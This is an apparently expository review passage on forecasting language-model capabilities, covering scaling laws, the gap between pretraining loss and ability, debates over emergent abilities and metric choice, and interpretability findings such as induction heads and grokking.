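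A more flexible formula can describe many of the irregular curves. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) multiply the power law by a term that bends it. With one bend, the error *y* at compute *C* is

$$y = a + b\,C^{-c_0}\left(1 + (C/d)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

On logarithmic axes, and after subtracting *a*, the slope changes from −*c*<sub>0</sub> to −(*c*<sub>0</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub>) around *C* = *d*, and *f* determines how gradually. The formula allows for a bend, but a developer can't learn from the formula alone where to expect one. If *f* is 0.1 and *c*<sub>1</sub> is 1, then at a tenth of the compute where the bend occurs, the extra term changes the result by about one part in 100 billion, which is too little to detect in small runs that stop there. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Extrapolating past a sharp bend requires data from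 close to it or beyond.

The order in which abilities appear may be easier to predict. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Neubig, 2026) reports tests of models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters on simple tasks in areas such as logic, mathematics and word forms. Different models reached a fixed accuracy on these tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. Models mostly learned tasks that combine several skills after the skills themselves. The researchers could also predict how accuracy would develop on simple combined tasks they had not yet tested. This is an improvement on the loss curve, which contains no information about order. However, it helps only when someone has already broken the ability down into its parts, which nobody has done for running a long cyberattack.

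Forecasters can also predict abilities without using pretraining loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, while others first predict an intermediate measure, such as a chess-style rating. The chosen method, which used release date and ratings, predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by the start of 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was somewhat high but close enough to be useful. However, agents were already doing fairly well on this benchmark when the forecast was made.

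### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pretraining is only the first stage of training, and pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from later stages. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) showed how large those gains can be. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 paper that made scaling laws for language models widely known.

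He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number fitted to a model's results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI, which created the index, set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, gives Kaplan's figures:

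| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Losses can only be meaningfully compared within a company, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Claude's losses therefore can't be compared with the much higher figures for OpenAI's models (the last four rows). From Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, the index rose by 10.5 points with almost no change in loss, which is about two doublings of the time horizon by Epoch AI's rough conversion. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o, or about three doublings, also at nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better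 than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index.

Kaplan's explanation is reinforcement learning, which developers apply after pretraining, so it cannot affect a loss measured on the raw pretrained model. It teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things. In o1 and o3, it also trained the model to write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before answering. Asked for 47 × 86, a model that answers immediately has to produce 4,042 in one step. A reasoning model can first write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then add them. A model can become much better at arithmetic this way without becoming any better at predicting ordinary text. Raschka describes pretraining as supplying the knowledge and later training as letting the model access it.

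The same loss can correspond to several very different levels of ability. This is a more basic problem than a steep curve, because no limit on the curve's slope can describe it. Inferring a limit on ability from a limit on loss therefore also requires limiting what happens after pretraining, including reinforcement learning and the tools available to the model.

The comparison holds up reasonably well, even though Kaplan had a case to make against relying on loss alone to limit AI development. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in public ones, which could distort a comparison between the two companies but not one between GPT-4o and o1, which are both OpenAI models. OpenAI also measured its models' losses itself. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out that these losses barely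 changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training.

An estimate from open-weight models suggests that pretraining still accounts for much of the progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted ECI scores to loss and release date for 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point yearly gain of the best open-weight models. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models, particularly if a cap on loss led developers to put all their effort into later training.

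Anthropic's models from 2026 also show a clearer link between loss and ability, though the gain in ability for a given reduction in loss varies. Claude Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and an index score of 169.9, while an unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.225 and scored 186.3. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, but Fable 5.2 gained about as much again only after loss fell by a further 0.011. An unreleased model from August scored 1.6 points below Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss at OpenAI had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, but according to 机器之心 their organisation, METR, saw no comparable acceleration in ECI scores.

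### A forecast of unnamed abilities

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks loss deserves more attention than it gets. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's pretraining losses and proposed the measure as a common basis for safety standards. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's held-out code and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but he does not specify what they will be.

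Raschka's calculation shows how little one can infer from loss values alone. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 37% for the correct next token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%. In Pachocki's range, the probability would be about 50%. Nobody could have predicted from a rise of ten percentage points that a model would become able to do research mathematics, and reinforcement learning presumably also contributed a good deal to the model that produced those results.

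Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, responded to the graph that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Taken literally, this may go a little too far, since OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's success on some programming problems from compute. But smaller models could already solve those problems some of the time, whereas research mathematics had no comparable scores to extrapolate. Pachocki (2026) doesn't claim that kind of foresight either, and in *An Alien Mind* calls large training runs experiments and admits that their results sometimes surprise OpenAI.

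A smooth loss curve still helps developers choose a model's size and the amount of data, and notice when a run is going wrong. With a fixed training recipe, it also allows a rough forecast of average scores across many tasks. 机器之心 reports that Pachocki goes further, arguing that loss can warn of abilities nobody has tested for, before potentially risky reinforcement learning begins. Loss can reasonably serve as a warning that something may change, but it cannot by itself show that a model will be unable to find serious flaws in widely used software. Showing that would require a measured link between loss and that ability, and a limit on what later training and tools can add.

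Loss measurements can also be misleading. Models may split text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token even if they predict the text equally well. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change in tokenization after GPT-4, and that OpenAI says it has little held-out data. Ivanov gives a deliberately silly example of how poorly loss can reflect ability. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to any text that contains a Z.

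Pachocki's forecast may soon be tested. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. If loss kept falling at the rate Cotra and Denain estimated for 2026, about 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in roughly two and a half months and 0.68 in four. The company could plan extra safety tests for that period, but it couldn't use the loss curve to decide which abilities to test for.

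## Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) were concerned that a model's loss was predictable while its abilities were not. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than any particular day. One of their examples was three-digit addition in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues worried that harmful abilities might likewise be missing from every small model and hard to anticipate in the large one.

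*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and most later work uses this definition. On a graph of score against training compute, the score stays near chance up to some point and then rises well above it, and extending the flat part would not have predicted the rise. On a test of simple addition, subtraction and multiplication, GPT-3 scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations. Google's LaMDA needed about 10<sup>23</sup>, so the threshold depended on the model family as well as the task.

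The Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is a second and more awkward case for forecasters. The largest versions of GPT-3 and of DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with up to about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's basic design was at fault and suggested changing it. Google then trained PaLM, which kept that design, with 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and it beat chance. GPT-3's developers had reasonably, but wrongly, concluded from the flat curve that more compute might not help.

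All these models are long obsolete, but the dispute they started is still relevant. It concerns two claims, that abilities appear sharply and that nobody can predict when. The second matters more for safety, because developers can prepare for a sharp change if they know when it will come. The 2022 graphs were poor evidence of true jumps because each model family had only a few sizes. Among the four GPT-3 versions that outsiders could query in early 2023, the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the second largest.

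### Ten steps in a row

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that models improve smoothly and that the researcher's choice of metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score, makes the improvement look sudden.

Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins the result. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent of one another, it completes the task with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>:

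| Success on each step | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the whole task | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The increase from 0.50 to 0.80 is a large improvement in the model, but it adds only 11 percentage points to the whole-task score. The increase from 0.80 to 0.95 is half as large and adds 49 points. Anyone who sees only the bottom row might think something dramatic happened between the second model and the third.

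This rise is steep but continuous. The slope of *p*<sup>*n*</sup> is *np*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which never exceeds *n*, so success on a ten-step task changes by at most ten times the change in per-step success (a Lipschitz bound of 10). The bound grows with the number of steps. On a 100-step task, per-step success of 0.95 gives a whole-task score of 0.6%, while 0.99 gives 37% and 0.999 gives 90%.

Small tests make the rise look even sharper. The first model in the table completes about one task in a thousand, so on a 100-question test it will score zero about nine times out of ten. A reader could easily conclude from that score that the model lacks the ability altogether.

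Real mistakes aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that misunderstands the task may get every step wrong, and one that checks its work may recover from an early slip. They claimed only that the simple formula reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. With exact matching, where an answer counts only if every digit is right, the ability to solve the longer problems seemed to appear suddenly. They then rescored the same answers by their edit distance from the right answer, counted in tokens. If the right answer is 6,912, then 6,913 scores zero under exact matching but is nearly right by edit distance. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

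"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports a test that kept the strict metric but used many more questions. Even the smallest models got answers exactly right more often than chance would allow, and accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as the paper's formula predicts. This is the stronger of the two results, since it doesn't depend on replacing the score people care about with a more lenient one.

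For other models, only published scores were available. BIG-Bench has more than 200 tasks and 39 preferred metrics, but over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had listed by hand appeared under two metrics, exact matching and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. That share would be more informative next to the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics, because widely used metrics will account for many of the emergent abilities even if the choice of metric has no effect.

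The effect doesn't require a task with many steps, since it also occurs with multiple-choice grade. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a smoothly changing internal score *Z* has to pass a threshold τ before the benchmark records a success. On a question with two options, moving the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade from 0 to 1. But the score on a whole test will rise sharply only if many of its questions cross their thresholds at around the same model size.

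Schaeffer and colleagues produced emergent abilities on purpose. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they used a metric they had devised, which counted only the photographs whose error was below a fixed cutoff, an "ability" to reconstruct images appeared suddenly. They got a similar effect with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only for classifying several images correctly in a row. Nobody had previously claimed to see emergence in vision models, so these results show convincingly that a metric can create the appearance of it, though not that a metric did so in any particular earlier case.

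The public version of the argument went further than the paper. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Rylan Schaeffer said that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable emergent abilities. The paper says explicitly that language models may have such abilities and that only some of the earlier claims look like mirages.

### When the strict score is the one that matters

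An all-or-nothing metric is often the right way to measure danger, even if it can be a crude way to mark arithmetic. If an intrusion into a computer network takes ten steps, an attacker who completes nine may gain nothing. When a model's success rate on each step rises smoothly from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the whole intrusion jumps from 11% to 60%. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about policy decisions, where the measure of most interest may itself be discontinuous.

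The smooth metric would have given a warning if someone had chosen it in advance and known how to convert it into the strict one. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six of the BIG-Bench tasks, loss on the correct answers improved in small models while their scores stayed near chance. But they couldn't tell from this at what model size the scores would rise.

Google DeepMind's safety report, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that general ability will grow without large jumps, but it concedes that "a focus on linear metrics may be hindsight bias", because researchers tend to find the smooth metric only after an ability has emerged on the natural one. It also notes that some tasks, such as writing working code, have no obvious smooth alternative. Edit distance works for addition because there is one right answer to compare with, but two programs that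 do the same job may share almost no lines. There is also no reference answer for an attack that hasn't been invented yet.

### Abilities that stay sharp

Some abilities still appear only past a threshold when measured with smoother metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve sets of questions at many points during training. They plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

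For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability the model assigned to the correct option and found the same threshold. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. That score improved before the threshold, but only to a level no better than 0.75, which is what a model would get by giving each of four options a probability of 25% regardless of the question (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²). Models could improve their score this way just by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without getting better at choosing right ones.

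In the mirage paper, LaMDA's apparent emergence on several BIG-Bench tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score. A smoothly improving Brier score isn't enough to show that the ability itself was growing, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. This problem doesn't affect the paper's arithmetic experiments.

Du and colleagues found a kink in the curve, where the score's slope changes from zero to positive and stays positive, without a jump in the score itself. An overseer who checks often enough would see the ability while it was still weak, but extrapolating from the flat part would give no warning. The value of 2.2 is also specific to their text and tokenizer, so another developer can't use it as a warning threshold.

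Snell and colleagues still saw emergence on two standard benchmarks when they scored models by probability. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including the length and variety of the words a small model produces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' inner workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases, since researchers have also observed sharp changes in continuous metrics and in networks' internal representations during single training runs.

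### Looking for an ability before it shows

If an ability has a threshold, a developer would like to know how far away that threshold is while every existing model still scores at chance. Snell and colleagues found a way to do this for some tasks using fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of one task.

A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher loss, and therefore at a weaker stage of pretraining, than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt. The more examples it trains on, the earlier this happens. The researchers fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples, *D*, and fitted a curve to the loss *E* at which each group began to improve:

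$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

The constants *k*, α and *C* come from fitting the curve. Extending the curve down to the few examples that a prompt can hold then gave a prediction for models with no fine-tuning.

To test the method, they fitted the curve using only versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, which were still at or very near chance, and compared the predictions with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. To see how early the method would have worked, they left out the stronger versions. It still worked with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold on school and university exam questions (MMLU) and mathematical word problems (GSM8K), but it needed about half for common-sense questions and for judging whether sentences are grammatical.

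This is progress on a problem that previously had no good method, but a factor of four gives little warning. DeepMind's report found only a few cases in which a model went from near chance to above 90% in one step. The two it describes, one of them GPT-4's success on Hindsight Neglect, each involved at least roughly ten times the compute of the earlier model. A forecaster using the earlier model would therefore have been too far from the threshold for this method to work.

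The method also needs examples of the task done correctly. These are easy to find for school mathematics, but for a dangerous task, collecting them and training a model on them may itself be risky. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Their most ambitious prediction was for a set of hard programming problems, of which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16%. They expected the ability to emerge at around 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), but could not check because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion.

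Another approach is to keep the same model and measure much smaller success rates. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, sampled answers to a problem until one passed. If the first correct answer comes on the 20,000th attempt, the estimated pass rate is 1 in 20,000. With a limit of around 100,000 attempts per problem, they found that small models that would score zero on an ordinary test succeeded around 1 time in 100,000, and that success rates rose steadily with model size.

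The expected curve follows from the same multiplication as in the ten-step task. If the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power of model size *N*, adding those losses together and converting the total back into a probability gives

$$\text{pass rate} \approx \exp(-c\,N^{-\alpha})$$

where *c* grows with the length and difficulty of the answer. Using this formula and smaller models, Hu and colleagues predicted the pass rate of a model with 2.4 billion parameters on HumanEval, the set of programming problems that OpenAI had used for its GPT-4 forecast, with a deviation of only 0.05%. Their sampling method deals with part of the difficulty in OpenAI's forecast, which needed small models that could already solve each problem sometimes. Here "sometimes" can mean once in 100,000 attempts.

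The method works poorly on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide the tiny success rates it is meant to detect. It also requires a quick, automatic way to check answers. Running a short program 100,000 times is practical, but 100,000 attempts at a task that takes an agent several hours may not be. On some tasks, the models also improved faster than the formula allows, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. In those cases, a forecast based on the formula would be too low, which is more dangerous than one that is too high.

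Later research, including *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025), has continued in this direction. However, the published tests of fine-tuning and repeated sampling described here used models far weaker than those of 2026, and most concerned abilities that other models already had. Nobody in these studies predicted a dangerous ability before any model had it and then confirmed the prediction.

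### Forecasting steps and forecasting outcomes

It is settled that a sharp rise in an all-or-nothing score does not show that the model itself changed sharply. Gradual improvement explains the most famous example, GPT-3's arithmetic, well. The stronger claim, that emergence is always a product of the metric, is wrong or at least unsupported, because some thresholds remain under continuous metrics.

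Much of the remaining disagreement is about what people want to predict. A smooth metric often works well for predicting whether next year's model will make fewer mistakes per step. It is harder to predict whether the model will be able to carry out a complete attack, even if every step improves smoothly. Suppose a forecaster expects per-step success of 0.95, give or take 0.02, which would be impressively accurate. The chance of success on the ten-step task could then be anywhere from 48% to 74%. With 100 steps, it could be anywhere from 0.07% to 5%, a nearly 70-fold difference.

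The forecaster also has to decide how many attempts to count. A model with per-step success of 0.50 completes the ten-step task about once in a thousand tries, so an ordinary test would probably record no ability. But an attacker who can easily make a thousand independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, would have a 62% chance of at least one success. That attacker could use the ability well before the single-attempt score rises sharply, and a safety test that gives the model one try at each task would miss it.

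## How networks come to learn things abruptly

Some abilities appear sharply even under continuous metrics, and test scores can't explain why. For a few simple abilities, researchers have looked inside the network and found what changed. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out which computations a network's parameters carry out.

### Induction heads

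A transformer's attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each averaging over the tokens with its own set of weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Okafor" and later reaches "Mrs" again. A head in an early layer has already added to each token a record of the token before it, so "Okafor" carries the record "came after Mrs". A head in a later layer, called the induction head, attends to the token with that record and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, even a random pair. It normally requires at least two layers, because the second head uses the output of the first.

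Olsson and colleagues tracked when this ability forms by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. A model that uses earlier text well should do better on the later token. Early in training, the difference was under 0.15 nats. It rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at the later position. For large models, the rise came perhaps 1 or 2% of the way through training.

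Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve has a bump there. Loss normally falls more and more slowly, but here it briefly falls faster. This is unusual because gaining a single ability usually barely changes the average loss.

The evidence that the heads cause the improvement is strong for small models. Removing them from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the benefit they got from earlier text. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single layer could do the matching, one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

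Even when a network's loss drops suddenly, its parts may change more gradually. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a controlled setting in which loss dropped suddenly as the induction circuit formed. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, many heads in such experiments developed induction-like behaviour gradually, and their combined effect caused the sharp drop.

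### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic results. One task was division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96. The network was trained on half of the equations, with each number represented by an arbitrary symbol, and had to work out the rest. It answered the training equations almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. It made very little progress on the others until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise. Power and colleagues chose settings that made the delay especially long, but they saw delayed generalisation, which they named grokking, on many such tasks when training data was scarce.

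Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network was doing. It added numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The network had learned to represent each number as a position on a circle and to add two numbers by combining their rotations. For each possible answer *c* to *a* + *b*, it computed

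$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could go back and measure how much of it was present at each point in training. Restricted loss measures how well the network does when only the parts of its output that use those five frequencies are kept. Excluded loss measures how badly it does on its training examples when those parts are removed. If the network still does well without them, it is relying on memory.

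The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, so the circuit was forming while the memorised answers still dominated the output. Test loss then dropped suddenly as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, removed the memorised solution. An overseer watching test accuracy would have seen no improvement for thousands of passes, although the network was making steady progress.

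Grokking may be a poor model of how large language models learn. Nanda and colleagues found that the gap between training and test performance disappears with enough training data, and large models typically train on far more text with much less repetition. Hidden progress before an abrupt gain is probably more general than grokking. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports internal features that developed gradually before sudden mastery, even when the network trained on each example only once.

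### Attention patterns and random seeds

A random seed is a number that determines the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the initial values of the parameters. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Pythia, a family of public language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. For each simple task, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's top choice was the correct next token.

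In one task, the model reads a string twice, with the last token missing the second time, and has to supply that token. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, depending on the random seed. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

The probability of the right token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the rise could have been steep but continuous. Baherwani and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

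They then looked for the cause by taking the attention patterns, the weights with which each head averages over the tokens, from the first checkpoint that solved a task and imposing them on the checkpoint before it. They did this one head at a time to see which heads most raised the probability of the right answer. Imposing the patterns of up to 16 such heads together gave the earlier checkpoint most of the ability. For the string-copying task, these heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to copy, much like the pair in an induction circuit.

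This is good causal evidence that most of the required machinery was already in place and that the attention patterns were the missing part. But the evidence is somewhat narrow, because each result comes from a single example, used both to choose the heads and to test them, and other examples of the same task emerged at different times. The models were also small and the abilities elementary, as Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge. The patch can't be used for prediction, because its patterns come from a later checkpoint that can already do the task.

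Artificial tasks with a known correct pattern helped explain why these patterns are hard to find. In one task, every output bit depended on whether the sum of three particular bits out of 16 was odd or even. Loss stayed flat and then fell in sudden drops, one for each output bit the model learned, and models trained with different random seeds learned the bits in different orders. Nudging the attention heads towards the correct pattern made learning smooth and almost immediate. In another task, the rule always involved a few neighbouring cells, but when the row was lengthened to 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 training steps.

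More heads helped in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for the pattern independently, which would partly explain why larger models do better. If each head had a 1% chance of finding a pattern in some stretch of training, the chance that at least one head found it would be about 8% with 8 heads and 28% with 32. The chance of learning the ability would then rise smoothly with model size, even though each model either learned it or didn't.

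*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) had found this kind of split by training far more copies. The team trained small transformers on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that did well. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

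Suppose 10% of training runs produce an ability at one model size and 90% do at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size has an 81% chance of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, and may conclude that the larger size made the ability possible, even though one in ten smaller models would also have it.

Some of the change in these experiments was abrupt. No models with one or two layers handled the longer sums, but a group of three-layer models did. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity needed to learn the task. Most runs didn't succeed until the models were much larger, so training only one model at each size could make the ability seem to require a much larger model than it does.

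The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of all-or-nothing accuracy. They also appeared in the 0.5-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5, after the researchers reset its last layers in 80 random ways and trained each copy further on news and a small share of exam questions. Some copies scored near zero on multiple-choice questions, while others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. This gap mostly depended on whether a copy had learned to answer in multiple-choice format, so it is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. But the distribution of training loss across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak, with no sign of the two groups.

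### Many jumps in a smooth total

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation of how abrupt learning can coexist with smooth loss curves. They suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a given skill or lacks it. Networks learn the most frequently used skills first, and the frequencies follow a power law. If the *k*-th skill matters for a fraction of predictions

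$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

then, after a network has learned the first *n* skills, the part of the loss that it can still remove is roughly proportional to *n*<sup>−α</sup>. This is the smooth power law that developers see, although every step in it is a jump.

Take α = 1 for easy arithmetic, and suppose that lacking a skill costs 1 nat on each prediction that needs it. The 50th skill then matters for about 0.024% of predictions:

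| Skills learned | Average removable loss | Loss on the 50th skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0579 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.0238 | 1 |
| 49 | 0.0123 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.0120 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0 |

Learning the 50th skill lowers the average by only 0.00024, even if that skill is writing a working exploit for a security flaw. A tight limit on how fast the average may fall would not help much, because learning about four skills of that size at once would lower it by only 0.001.

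Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 separate puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that sudden gains on individual skills can produce a smooth average, but the data had been designed to fit the theory. On real text, across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting those tokens draws on many skills. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, since a gradual curve could also mean that the underlying ability isn't made of discrete skills.

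Later work gives the theory mixed support. Baherwani and colleagues confirmed that Pythia models abruptly learn to continue a numbered list, one of the skills Michaud and colleagues had identified. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites research that separated the loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs hidden in the average. However, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the quantization model to derive a scaling law.

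If the theory is roughly right, a forecaster who knew a dangerous skill's place in the order in which networks learn skills could estimate when a network would learn it, but nobody has worked out this order for real text.

### Steps, sizes and seeds

An ability can appear abruptly during a single training run, between one model size and the next, or between two runs that differ only in their random seed, and each case needs different monitoring.

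Testing more often during a training run lets developers see an abrupt gain as it develops. Induction heads formed over about 2.5 billion tokens, so a developer who tested every 10 billion tokens would probably see the model only before and after they formed.

Testing more often doesn't fill a gap between model sizes; that requires training models in between. If results vary with the random seed, each size also needs several training runs to separate the effect of size from chance. Repeated runs are affordable only for small models, and they still leave uncertainty. Even if ten runs all fail to learn something, the chance of success on the next run could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

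A developer that can afford only one run at the largest size therefore can't assume that the resulting model is typical of its training recipe. It has to test the model it intends to deploy, and test again if it repeats the training, even with the same data and design. How much this matters depends on the ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes evidence that abilities generally emerge at similar stages across random seeds, though some runs differ substantially.

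### Whether internal measures can give warning

Nanda and colleagues could see the addition circuit forming long before test accuracy rose, so similar measures might warn developers of other abilities before they appear. But they could do this only because they had already trained the network to the end and analyzed the finished circuit. Their measures apply only to small networks on that task, and they said they could not predict when the sudden change would come.

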